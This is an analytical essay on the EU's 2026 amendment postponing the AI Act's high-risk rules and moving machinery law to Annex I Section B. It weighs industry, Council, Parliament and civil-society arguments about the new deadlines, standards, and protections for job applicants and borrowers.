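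William Fry, an Irish law firm, objected that nobody knew when the standards would be in place or when the Commission would decide. A company could have prepared early for a date that might move by a year, or waited and risked having only six months. Companies would also have found it hard to write contracts or budgets around the date.

Another weakness of the proposal was that the Commission would have judged whether the guidelines it wrote and the standards it approved were good enough for the rules to apply. Parliament and the Council had set the original dates themselves, but they would have handed this decision to the Commission, whose delays had helped create the problem.

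A movable date could also have given companies a reason to draft slowly. Companies that will have to follow the standards send experts to the committee that writes them, and under the Commission's plan a late standard could have postponed their duties. A fixed date removes that incentive. There is no evidence that anyone stalled to gain time, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to a survey of the committee, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts.

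Parliament and the Council therefore kept the Commission's final dates and dropped the decision. In recital 40 they tell the Commission to have the support ready "in due time" to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. Companies gained a date they could plan for but lost the guarantee of some time to use the support before the duties began, unless the final date came first.

### Impossible to comply, or only more expensive

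Standards are voluntary, and most companies could have complied without them. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. It could have chosen its tests, documented its reasons and sold the tool lawfully in August 2026. The recitals are consistent with this, since the lawmakers wrote of burdens and costs and did not claim that nobody could comply.

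Biometric systems are the main exception. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider can assess its own biometric system without an outside certifying body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules written by the Commission). Neither existed on 2 August 2026. A company with a new face recognition system would therefore have needed a certifying body, and if none had been designated for that kind of system, the company could not have sold it lawfully.

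For everyone else, the argument is about fairness and waste, and it is still a serious one. A company that guessed wrong about the required tests could be fined, and even if it guessed right, it might have to repeat its work once the standard appeared. Missing authorities made this worse because companies trying to comply had nobody to ask, and their careless competitors had less reason to fear an inspection.

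The case is weakest for deployers. The Commission requested standards on the technical requirements, quality management and conformity assessment, which are all the provider's responsibility. A supermarket chain doesn't need a technical standard to tell job applicants that software is scoring them, or to put a competent person in charge of the software. The lawmakers postponed those duties too, which hurts the applicants whom the rules protect.

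Postponing deployers' duties along with providers' is partly defensible. A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions for use, and the Act does not oblige the provider to write them until its own duties apply. Starting the two sets of duties on different dates would also have made the law more complicated. But these reasons hardly apply to the notice to applicants. Lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date for that duty without waiting for any standard.

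### Who was responsible for the delay

EU institutions and national governments caused part of the delay that the recitals cite, although the lawmakers could not write the standards for CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

The Commission first requested standards before the Act was final, and it didn't issue a request that matched the final text until June 2025, eleven months after the Act was published. It then missed its deadline for the classification guidelines. National governments were late in setting up authorities, and they approved a postponement in the Council partly because of that delay.

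The Commission also had a substitute for late standards that it chose not to use. Article 41 allows it to adopt common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of compliance. In April 2025, 15 months before the deadline, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, though it might issue guidance. Recital 40 nonetheless lists the "delayed availability" of common specifications among the reasons for the new dates.

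In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) concludes that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and does not defend the old deadline, but she complains that lawmakers moved the dates without fixing the rules.

The institutions were partly to blame for the delay, but that does not invalidate the case for postponing. A software company in Lyon could do nothing about a late guideline, and it would have been odd to make it bear the consequences of the Commission's slowness. Still, the delay was more within the institutions' control than the recitals suggest, and the same institutions now have to meet the new dates.

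### Whether the support will be ready by the new dates

The dates are now set in law, and only another amendment can change them. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that some of the standards will arrive shortly before 2 December 2027, and that those on data and bias may not arrive by then.

EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of public comment to its citation in the Official Journal. The draft on risk management is the next most important, and its drafters had hoped to finish it by mid-December 2025. It went out for enquiry in May 2026, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. In Germany, the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft. If the draft takes as long as EN 18286 did after public comment, the Commission would cite it in early August 2027,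 leaving makers of stand-alone systems four months to use it. The Commission's original plan would have given them six months, unless the final date came first.

The draft on logging seems to have slipped in a similar way. The committee had planned to send it out in January 2026 as part of a combined standard that also covered transparency and human oversight, but then split that standard into three. The Slovenian edition of the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 1 July 2026.

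By the same calculation, public comment on the standards for bias and datasets would have to end by roughly mid-March 2027 for the Commission to cite them by the day the rules begin to apply. At the end of 2025, the committee was still waiting for working drafts of both, and its members were asking for more contributions on datasets.

One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and the later ones could move faster. The Commission now reviews each draft before the public enquiry, which should catch problems sooner, such as those in the cybersecurity draft. CEN and CENELEC can also skip the final vote. But quality management was probably one of the easier subjects because it concerns a company's procedures, while measuring bias raises questions on which experts disagree.

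The Commission's remaining guidance will also come late. The amending law gives it until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale, three months before providers of stand-alone systems have to start monitoring. Makers of products with embedded AI have until August 2028, but they are also waiting for a further set of standards, which the lawmakers ask for in recital 21, combining the AI Act's requirements with those of the sectoral laws. The committee has to base these on AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, and only one has been cited so far.

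## The dispute over AI in regulated products

The April talks failed over Parliament's plan to move all twelve laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. The plan would have affected makers of machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, none of whom faced the August 2026 deadline.

Supporters of the move had reasons to tie it to the postponement. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned in its *Q&A* (2026) that a delay alone would leave manufacturers with the same problem in 2027 or 2028. The August date also gave Parliament's negotiators leverage they would have lost once the delay was law.

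### What moving a law to Section B does

A robot arm that packs goods next to factory workers might use a camera and an AI program to stop when a hand comes too close. If the program keeps learning after installation, machinery law requires an outside body to assess it as a safety component, so it is high-risk under the AI Act.

Under the original Act, machinery law was in Section A, so the robot's maker had to meet both the safety requirements of machinery law and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(3), the maker would follow the machinery procedure, and the outside body would check the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure. The factory that bought the robot would have had a deployer's duties.

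Almost none of this applies directly to products under Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), which the European Parliament and Council adopted, only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 apply. Several of those closing articles require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under a product law. The requirements therefore apply to the robot only after the Commission has written them into machinery law.

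The lawmakers required the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the Commission adopts and that either Parliament or the Council can block. The additions must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the rules start for other embedded systems.

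The robot's maker should have roughly the same work under one law instead of two. The factory's duties change more, because Article 26, on deployers, no longer applies to the robot and the Commission does not have to carry it over into machinery law. The AI Act will not require the factory to appoint a competent overseer or inform its workers, though workplace law may require something similar. The AI Act's fines no longer apply to the robot either, so only the penalties under machinery law remain.

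### The case for moving twelve laws

The best-known supporter was the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* quotes him telling German chief executives that he would try to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket" where possible. He made this promise at the Hannover Messe, a trade fair, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). The EPP pressed the same demand in Parliament. Supporters of the demand wanted to spare companies such as Siemens and Bosch from double regulation, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*.

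DIGITALEUROPE made the argument at greatest length on 9 April, when it published replies to ten criticisms. It denied that industry wanted weaker rules. It said companies wanted a single route to compliance because the maker of a robot or a medical device had to run two separate assessments on the same product and could not merge them.

That overstates the problem. In a later answer in the same document, DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges that Article 43(3) already put the AI Act's requirements into the product assessment and allowed one body to check both those requirements and the product rules. Its stronger objections are about how this would have worked in practice.

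A certifying body could carry out the joint assessment only if an authority had checked it against the AI Act's criteria. Most had not been checked, and only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to apply for designation under the Act. A manufacturer whose usual certifier did not apply would have had to find another one or hire two.

Standards caused a second difficulty. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The AI Act kept that option only if the manufacturer also followed harmonised standards for the AI requirements, and those standards were late. A company used to certifying its own products could therefore have needed to pay an outside body to assess them, even though its product law did not require this.

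DIGITALEUROPE also pointed to mismatched concepts in the AI Act and medical device law. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", while medical device law uses "significant change", so an update to a program that reads scans might need a new assessment under one law but not the other. The association also wrote that a manufacturer cannot both reduce risk as far as technically feasible, as the AI Act demands, and accept a risk because the clinical benefit justifies it. This example is weaker because Article 9 of the AI Act also allows residual risk that the provider judges acceptable.

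*Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, cites Commission estimates of up to €319,000 in extra compliance costs for a single high-risk product, or between €23,850 and €40,400 if the company can build on existing systems. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher, and adds that industrial AI sells in small numbers, which raises the cost per unit. The lower range is probably more relevant to established manufacturers, because product law already required them to run risk management and, for medical devices, quality management systems. Industry based its own case on these existing requirements.

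Supporters could also point to a precedent, since AI in cars and aircraft was already in Section B. DIGITALEUROPE remarked that nobody accused those industries of escaping the AI Act. Marine equipment was also in Section B, although its law follows the same model as the laws in Section A. The idea had support outside trade associations too. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, recommended more sectoral rules and a shift from the logic of Section A to that of Section B.

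### The case for keeping them in Section A

Opponents feared that the products would go without AI rules for years. Their main evidence was *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), a review of the twelve laws by TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing and certification companies. TÜV AI.Lab found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of the laws. Medical device law, for instance, has general rules on software and risk management but does not mention AI.

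Toys are the clearest example of the difficulty. Lawmakers left AI out of the EU's new Toy Regulation, adopted in 2025, because the AI Act already covered it, and the regulation's recitals refer makers of toys with AI to that Act. If toys had moved to Section B with no other changes, the recitals would have referred toy makers to a law that hardly applied to them.

Machinery law was a partial exception. It requires makers of machines that change their own behaviour to keep those machines within set limits, record their safety-relevant decisions and make it possible to correct them. It also has some rules for autonomous mobile machines. TÜV AI.Lab objected that this leaves out stationary machines whose AI finished its training before sale, which it considers especially common. This gap probably matters less than it seems, because the AI Act treats an embedded system as high-risk only if product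 law requires an outside assessment. Some of those machines would therefore have fallen outside the Act's high-risk rules anyway.

TÜV AI.Lab estimated that lawmakers could not finish adding AI rules to the product laws before 2028 or 2029, and that the rules would not be binding until the early or mid-2030s. It called this a gap of five to ten years. The agreed postponement to August 2028 would have caused part of that gap anyway. Measured from that date, the move would have added roughly two to seven years.

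DIGITALEUROPE replied that the finding about the eleven laws described the situation before the move. Afterwards, it said, the Commission would fill the gap with delegated acts, which take much less time than amending twelve laws. This was a good answer on speed, and the later settlement on machinery used the same method. But it did not answer TÜV AI.Lab's more serious objection that Parliament's text stated an aim without obliging anyone to legislate. DIGITALEUROPE itself wrote only that the text empowered the Commission to act. If the Commission had never used that power, the products would have stayed without AI rules.

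Both organisations had money at stake. DIGITALEUROPE represents manufacturers that would save on compliance, and it accused the certification industry of defending a steady supply of compulsory assessments, from which the TÜV companies earn fees. The TÜV association and the testing company DEKRA signed an open letter of 11 March, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), together with AlgorithmWatch, the Open Knowledge Foundation and The Future Society, three groups that earn no such fees. The signatories argued that a dozen sets of AI rules would mean more bureaucracy for companies, because standards, timetables and test procedures would diverge. They wanted the Commission to deal with overlaps through clear guidelines.

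Unions, doctors and consumer groups objected on behalf of the people who would work with these products or depend on them. According to DIGITALEUROPE's account of its critics, the German trade union confederation DGB warned Germany's labour minister that people working alongside machines would lose the Act's protection. The consumer organisation BEUC and European associations of doctors and hospitals were among 32 organisations that signed a letter on 7 April.

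The Commission defended the AI Act as a single law for all sectors, but its separate December 2025 proposal on medical devices would move those devices to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE cited that proposal against the Commission.

Merz's coalition was also divided. According to a Euractiv report summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the Social Democrats in the German parliament wrote to their colleagues in Brussels the day before the April session, under the heading "VERY URGENT!", and asked them to resist any weakening of the Act's common approach. They said that weakening it would leave gaps in protection and suit foreign companies better than European ones. heise online reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, accused Merz of holding the legislative process hostage.

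The governments continued to resist Parliament's plan through April. A note of 17 April from the Council of the European Union (2026) recorded no support for it. Five days later, the ambassadors' opposition was "near unanimous", which suggests that at least one government, presumably Germany's, no longer opposed it. DIGITALEUROPE had claimed that economy ministries in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Poland were open to the merger or to related ideas. If so, they had not persuaded the rest of their governments.

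### What the Council offered

The Cypriot presidency answered Parliament's complaint about duplication without moving any law. The note of 30 April, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), sets out the six-part package that it had put to Parliament two days earlier:

- The Commission could switch off particular AI Act requirements for a product if the sectoral law protected people at least as well. This power would go into a new Article 2(13).
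- The Commission would publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the procedures under the two laws.
- A provider would not have to examine risks that its system manifestly did not pose. The maker of a safety component for a machine, for example, could leave out most fundamental rights.
- Manufacturers would keep whatever choice of assessment procedure their product law gave them, including the option of relying on harmonised standards.
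- The Commission would ask the standards bodies for standards that covered the AI Act and the product laws together.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" would reduce the number of systems that counted as high-risk.

The presidency argued that this would remove duplication as effectively as a move to Section B, with less disruption and no further delay to the standards. The offer addresses most of the practical complaints in DIGITALEUROPE's paper but does little about the shortage of certifying bodies.

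The ambassadors then had four options. Option A was to add nothing. Option B would require the Commission to use its new power by 2 August 2027 and would extend that power to the duty to have a quality management system. Option C would extend it further, to Articles 17 to 25, which contain most duties of providers and those of importers and distributors. Options A, B and C would leave every law in Section A. Option D would move the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

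### What became law

The final text combines the content of option C with option D. It also differs from the April offer in several smaller ways.

| Issue | Council's offer of 28 April | Law in force since 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Laws moved to Section B | None | Machinery |
| Duties the Commission may limit for other products | Articles 9 to 15 | Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 |
| Deadline for the Commission to do so | None | 2 August 2027 |
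| Form of the decision | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Risks a system manifestly does not pose | Provider may ignore them | No such rule |
| Product that needs outside assessment only for cybersecurity | AI in it can be high-risk | AI in it is not high-risk by the product route |

The guidelines, the joint standards and the choice of assessment procedure went into the law almost unchanged. The clause on irrelevant risks was left out, perhaps because its main example was machinery, which was being moved out of Section A.

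Parliament has more influence over the Commission's delegated acts than over its implementing acts. The Commission consults a committee of national experts on an implementing act, and Parliament has no veto. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act under Article 2(13) within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted a delegated act on the last permitted day, the act might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the duties begin.

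The critics lost the argument about where machinery belonged, but they did get the safeguard missing from Parliament's original text. The Commission "shall" adopt the new requirements, which must give protection consistent with the AI Act. However, the text sets only a date by which the requirements must apply, with no deadline for adopting them. Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to consider them, so the Commission would have to finish by about the start of April 2028 even if manufacturers got no time to prepare.

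The lawmakers provided no fallback if the Commission misses the August 2028 date, and the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to machines directly. The Commission has already missed deadlines under this law. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but standards only help companies meet requirements that exist.

Under Article 2(13), relief for products covered by the eleven laws still in Section A depends on the Commission. The Bavarian business association vbw (2026) tells its members that they gain nothing from the provision until the Commission has specified the systems, duties and conditions. The Commission may limit a duty only if the sectoral law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection stays the same.

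Those conditions could mean that the power rarely applies. If TÜV AI.Lab is right that eleven laws contain no AI rules, few of them can match the AI Act's requirements on training data or human oversight. Makers of medical devices are the most likely to benefit, and makers of toys or lifts are less likely to. Medical device law already requires risk management and quality management systems, and these could count because the test in Article 2(13) is equal protection, whether or not the sectoral rule mentions AI.

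The new definition of "safety component", like the old one, covers components that fulfil a safety function and those whose failure would be dangerous. It now specifies that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Article 6 now adds that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, efficiency, automation, user assistance or quality control do not count as safety components.

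Suppose the packing robot has a second AI program that plans its movements to save electricity. Under Article 6(1b), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose would otherwise put it outside the definition. The program therefore counts if a fault in it could swing the arm into a worker. A program that inspects the packed boxes for crooked labels stays outside the definition. The change spares companies from arguing about harmless features, and it probably excludes few systems that could hurt someone.

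The change may matter more for connected devices. Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The April draft treated cybersecurity like health and safety for this purpose, but the final text does not. On a plain reading, AI in a device that needs outside assessment only for its cybersecurity is no longer high-risk under the product route. This would benefit makers of radio equipment, even though the law covering their products stayed in Section A.

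The negotiations left one of industry's main complaints unresolved. Manufacturers of Section A products can still assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. The lawmakers confirmed that high-risk status does not in itself require manufacturers to hire an outside body for the assessment, but that assurance is of limited use until the standards exist.

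### How far each side got

Parliament got its way on only one of the twelve laws. Its rapporteur, Kokalari, said the Council had been less ambitious about reducing bureaucracy. The result was better for Germany, because the one law covered machinery, which Agence Europe reported was one of Germany's key demands. Kokalari denied that the concession was for Germany alone and said that many European companies had complained about the rules for machines.

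Other industries were disappointed. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery but told Bracy that the deal was a "missed opportunity" for medical technology, where it says 95% of companies are start-ups or small or medium-sized businesses. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wanted the same exemption for medical devices and radio equipment.

The ambassadors had opposed moving even some of the twelve laws, but the Council gave way on one and kept the structure it had defended for the other eleven. Opponents outside the Council were less satisfied. Agustin Reyna, the head of BEUC, spoke of "dangerous loopholes" and objected in particular to leaving so much to later delegated acts. datensicherheit.de's *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Sektor-Exit’* (2026) reports that the TÜV association called the result mixed and predicted legal uncertainty and more bureaucracy for machinery.

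The interval between the two sessions changed the outcome. On 28 April the presidency had no authority to offer to move the machinery law, but two days later it was asking the ambassadors for permission. Parliament's refusal also led to a wider Article 2(13), with a deadline and a parliamentary veto. The presidency might have made some of these concessions later that night if Parliament's team had stayed, but it would hardly have offered to move the machinery law, because the ambassadors were so firmly against moving any law.

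That was a real gain for machine makers, provided the Commission delivers by 2028. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices got mostly a stronger promise from the extra week. Companies with stand-alone systems gained nothing from the changes to Annex I, though the wait had put their postponement at risk.

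## The case against postponing

Digital-rights and consumer groups wanted the high-risk rules to apply on 2 August 2026, as Parliament and the Council had enacted them. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo has almost the opposite complaint, that the lawmakers left badly designed rules unchanged.

### The letter of 15 April

Thirteen days before the talks failed, 41 organisations asked Parliament, the Council and the Commission to reject the AI Omnibus outright, according to *Open Letter* (2026), a summary by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi). The signatories included Amnesty International, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch.

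Rejecting the Omnibus would have kept the August date, yet the letter, which EDRi (2026) published in full, hardly argues about dates. The signatories warn that people would lack "adequate and timely protection" from systems such as biometric identification or AI in schools. They spend the rest of the letter on other matters:

- The Commission had published no impact assessment and held no adequate public consultation.
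- It wanted to let providers skip public registration when they decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk.
- Authorities that protect fundamental rights would find it harder to get documents directly from companies.
- Parliament wanted to move the sectoral laws.

The campaigners won part of this. Providers must still register systems that they themselves exempt, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, another signatory, considers civil society's most important success. But providers no longer have to publish their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system.

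Nine of the signatories made a fuller case against the delay in June, in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They point out that employers, schools, police forces and migration authorities already use high-risk systems, and argue that the EU should have dealt with late standards by issuing guidance and funding the authorities. AlgorithmWatch's own page, also titled *The AI Omnibus*, lists the protections people would go without during the delay, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring. Amnesty International's *EU* quotes Damini Satija, a programme director there, who expected automated decisions about benefits, jobs and education to become harder to detect and challenge. She was talking about the whole Digital Omnibus, which also covers data protection.

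The consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay, though it did not sign this letter. A week earlier it had signed a letter on regulated products, HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which does not address the dates. In February, BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also proposed a fallback in which the duties to inform people and explain decisions would start on time, and any extension would be short, unconditional and non-renewable. In April, BEUC again asked the negotiators to make any extension unconditional and non-renewable. The lawmakers made the delay unconditional by fixing the dates, but they could not have made it non-renewable, because no EU law can stop later lawmakers from amending it.

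### What people have to wait for

The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the requirements an individual would notice. Under the old date, someone who applied for a job at the supermarket chain after 2 August 2026 would have learned that software was helping to decide. A competent person would have overseen the score, and the software company would have had to check its training data for bias before selling the tool. If the tool is new, the applicant can expect all this from December 2027. The delay is 16 months, though EDRi gives it as 15 and Raposo as 17.

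The delay also covers the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must work out whom it could harm and what they will do about it. A benefits office or an asylum authority can now introduce a system without that assessment.

BEUC gives the most weight to the duty to inform people, because a person who doesn't know that software scored them can't ask for an explanation or complain. The postponement doesn't formally cover the Act's right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right applies only to decisions that rely on a high-risk system from Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is postponed, so applicants probably can't use it before December 2027.

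The odd result is that the provider of a chatbot that interviews applicants must already make sure they know it is a machine, but the AI Act does not yet oblige anyone to tell applicants that a program is scoring their CVs.

The amendment also weakened employers' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Employers must now only "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. While the oversight rules do not apply, the recruiter who reads the scores may therefore know less about them than the original Act intended.

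Lawmakers postponed the duty to find and correct bias, but providers and deployers may already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for that purpose under strict conditions. EDRi and BEUC dislike how broad this permission now is because they fear that companies will reuse the data.

### What other laws still cover

Hiring and lending software was still subject to other laws. The amended Act states that EU data protection law continues to apply, and equality and consumer law apply regardless of the AI Act's dates.

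| Postponed duty under the AI Act | Closest protection in other EU law |
|---|---|
| Tell people that a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them | Data protection law requires notice of significant decisions that software makes alone |
| Have a competent person oversee the system | Data protection law gives a right to human intervention in many of those decisions |
| Check training data for bias before sale | Equality law bans discriminatory treatment, with or without software |
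| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data |

Borrowers are probably the best protected. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask for a human review and an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically.

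Job applicants have less legal protection. A recruiter usually makes the final choice, so an employer can argue that software did not decide alone and that the data protection rules on automated decisions do not apply. The AI Act's notice requirement would apply even then, because it also covers systems that only help with a decision.

Under equality law, if an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, while the evidence of a pattern is in the provider's test results and the employer's logs, both of which the AI Act would have required. Authorities that enforce equality law can request documents that companies keep under the Act, but companies do not have to produce most of them until the high-risk rules start.

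Outside employment, EU equality law has more gaps. For services such as loans, it covers discrimination based on ethnic origin and sex but not age or disability, though many national laws go further. EU equality law also excludes differences in treatment based on nationality, which matters to asylum seekers.

Data protection law may become weaker during the delay, which would undermine any defence of the postponement that relies on existing law. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position on the data part of the Commission's package, which the site expects to reduce data protection. In November it reported on a study by the European Trade Union Institute that found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

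### Whether the August rules would have protected anyone

EDRi's June paper and BEUC's papers describe risks but don't identify anyone who suffered harm that the high-risk rules would have prevented. The papers appeared before 2 August, so they could hardly have identified a victim of the delay. The only scandal in BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) is the use of Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The high-risk rules are not aimed at image generators, so keeping the August date would not have helped those victims.

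Harm from the delay will be hard to establish because companies do not yet have to produce the notices, logs and incident reports that would expose a discriminatory hiring tool. So a shortage of known victims in 2027 would not show that the delay was harmless.

Supporters of the postponement reply that a duty protects few people if nobody can assess or enforce it. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Hanane Taidi, head of the TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies. She said that many member states had missed the deadline for naming authorities, and that until they caught up "the system cannot fully function". Her statement supports the case for postponing, though she was not asking for more time. BEUC lists the TIC Council among the opponents of a pause, and the TIC Council's members would earn fees from assessments.

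The reply is convincing for the technical requirements. With no agreed measure of bias and no inspector, a careless provider could have written "no significant bias found" without anyone checking. The deadline wasn't needed for conscientious providers, who would have tested for bias and could have done so without it.

The argument for postponing is much less convincing for duties that an ordinary person can check. Applicants know whether they received a notice, and a works council can find out whether anyone is overseeing the software. Duties also do not depend entirely on inspectors, since customers can write them into contracts. An authority that starts work late may still be able to punish earlier breaches.

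EDRi's alternative to postponing was better guidance and properly funded authorities, which was good advice in 2025. By the end of April 2026, more funding could no longer have produced a standard on bias in time for the August deadline. BEUC's fallback was more realistic because the duty to inform people did not depend on such a standard.

### Rewarding those who waited

The delay also affects how companies will treat the next deadline. Suppose two firms sell recruitment tools. One spent the year before August 2026 testing its data and writing documentation, and the other did nothing. After the postponement, the second firm has saved that money and can undercut the first for another sixteen months. It may also start with finished guidelines and standards, while the first may have to repeat some tests.

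BEUC makes this point without an example or a figure when it warns that reopening the Act would undermine the efforts of responsible businesses. The first firm can still show its tests to cautious customers, or to a court if an applicant sues. But it would have had those benefits anyway, and it lost the advantage it expected over firms that broke the law.

The exemption for systems already on the market makes waiting even more attractive. EDRi warns that providers now have a reason to launch before December 2027. Under Recital 39 of the amending law, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterward with no additional duties, as long as the design does not change.

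Because the exemption's cut-off moved with the deadline, tools that go on sale during the delay may never come under the rules. Systems that public authorities use, such as those that affect benefit claimants and asylum seekers, must comply by August 2030, but tools that private companies use on job or loan applicants have no such date. Software changes often, so many tools will lose the exemption when they are significantly changed. But a provider that wants to keep it has a reason to put off those changes, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

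The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that powerful companies can now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Liberties, another signatory of the April letter, complains of rules being "dismantled before they take effect". One delay could also lead to another. If enough companies expect a further postponement and do nothing, the market will again be unprepared as the deadline approaches, and lawmakers accepted that as a reason the first time.

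One postponement does not establish a pattern, and the fixed dates are meant to prevent further delays. But the standards on bias may well not be ready by December 2027, so a company could reasonably bet on a second postponement. BEUC goes further and says that the companies that called for a pause were mainly responsible for slowing the standards down. Its source is a July 2025 letter by opponents of the pause, which is weak evidence for such a serious accusation.

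### The objection that nothing was fixed

Raposo published her critique on 1 September 2026. Extra time helps only if the obstacles disappear in the meantime, and she believes the main ones are in the Act's design.

Her best example is the standards, which are supposed to work across healthcare, policing and education. She expects a standard that suits one field to be "close to meaningless for another". An acceptable error rate for a program that marks homework, for instance, could be disastrous for one that assesses evidence in an asylum case. If the committee writes a standard general enough for both, it may leave each provider with the choices it faces now, a problem that later dates don't solve.

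She has a similar complaint about certification. The amendment makes it easier for one outside body to check a product under both the AI Act and product law, but that helps only if enough bodies are competent in both. She also thinks it is still unclear how national authorities, the AI Office and the AI Board (made up of member state representatives) are supposed to work together.

She credits the lawmakers with addressing a real problem by creating an EU-level regulatory sandbox with priority access for smaller firms, though she doubts that many companies will volunteer. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause and get no tax relief or similar benefit in return for the scrutiny.

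Raposo makes a better case that the Act is unclear than that its requirements are excessive. She criticises the "excessive demand" on high-risk systems but does not name a requirement she would drop. One of her examples, the amount of computing power above which a general-purpose AI model counts as a systemic risk, has nothing to do with the high-risk rules.

She also understates what the amendment changed. Besides moving machinery out of Section A, it lets companies with up to 750 employees file simplified technical documentation and limits their fines to the lower of the two maximums. These changes reduce burdens in exactly the way she says the reform failed to. BEUC opposed them because a company of that size can sell a hiring or credit tool that affects a very large number of people.

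Raposo calls the Omnibus a missed opportunity, while EDRi fears that it has made reopening digital laws normal. If EDRi is right, lawmakers may reopen the Act again and consider the rewrite Raposo wanted, so companies have another reason to delay compliance.

The critics agree more than they appear to about complicated rules. Raposo argues that such rules protect rights badly, because uncertainty favours whoever can afford lawyers. The Good Lobby, whose Italian counterpart signed the April letter, worries that the people most affected by AI systems may be the least able to use such rules to challenge those systems. A law that only specialists can follow may be of little use to a rejected job applicant, even after December 2027.

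## What the law was while the talks went on

The AI Act and its deadlines stayed the same after the talks failed in April 2026. The Act had been in force since August 2024, and its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were still due to apply from 2 August 2026. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, described the situation that week as "status quo". The failure therefore did not create the "total legal vacuum of chaos" for European industry that the Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak accused the EPP of risking. She made the accusation on 29 April, hours after the talks failed, in a Greens/EFA press release that blamed the EPP for the delay.

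Van Sparrentak was warning of a danger more than describing the law. Her group, Greens/EFA, used milder and more accurate words after the deal of 7 May, when its *AI trilogue* (2026) described the postponed talks as having risked "huge uncertainty". A company could look up its deadline in the Act that spring, but it could not know whether Parliament and the Council would change it in time.

The TÜV association also warned of a vacuum that week, according to heise online, but it meant the years that products might spend without AI rules if lawmakers moved them to sectoral law.

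### When the new dates became binding

The high-risk rules would start to apply automatically on 2 August unless another law was in force by then. In their release of 7 May, the Greens say that these rules will "enter into force" in December 2027, but they have been in force since 2024 and do not apply yet.

In early April, Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reported that the negotiators would probably need a political agreement before June for the delay to take effect in time. They reached one on 7 May, but it was not legally binding on companies. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) noted on 27 May that the changes would take legal effect only once they were formally adopted and published.

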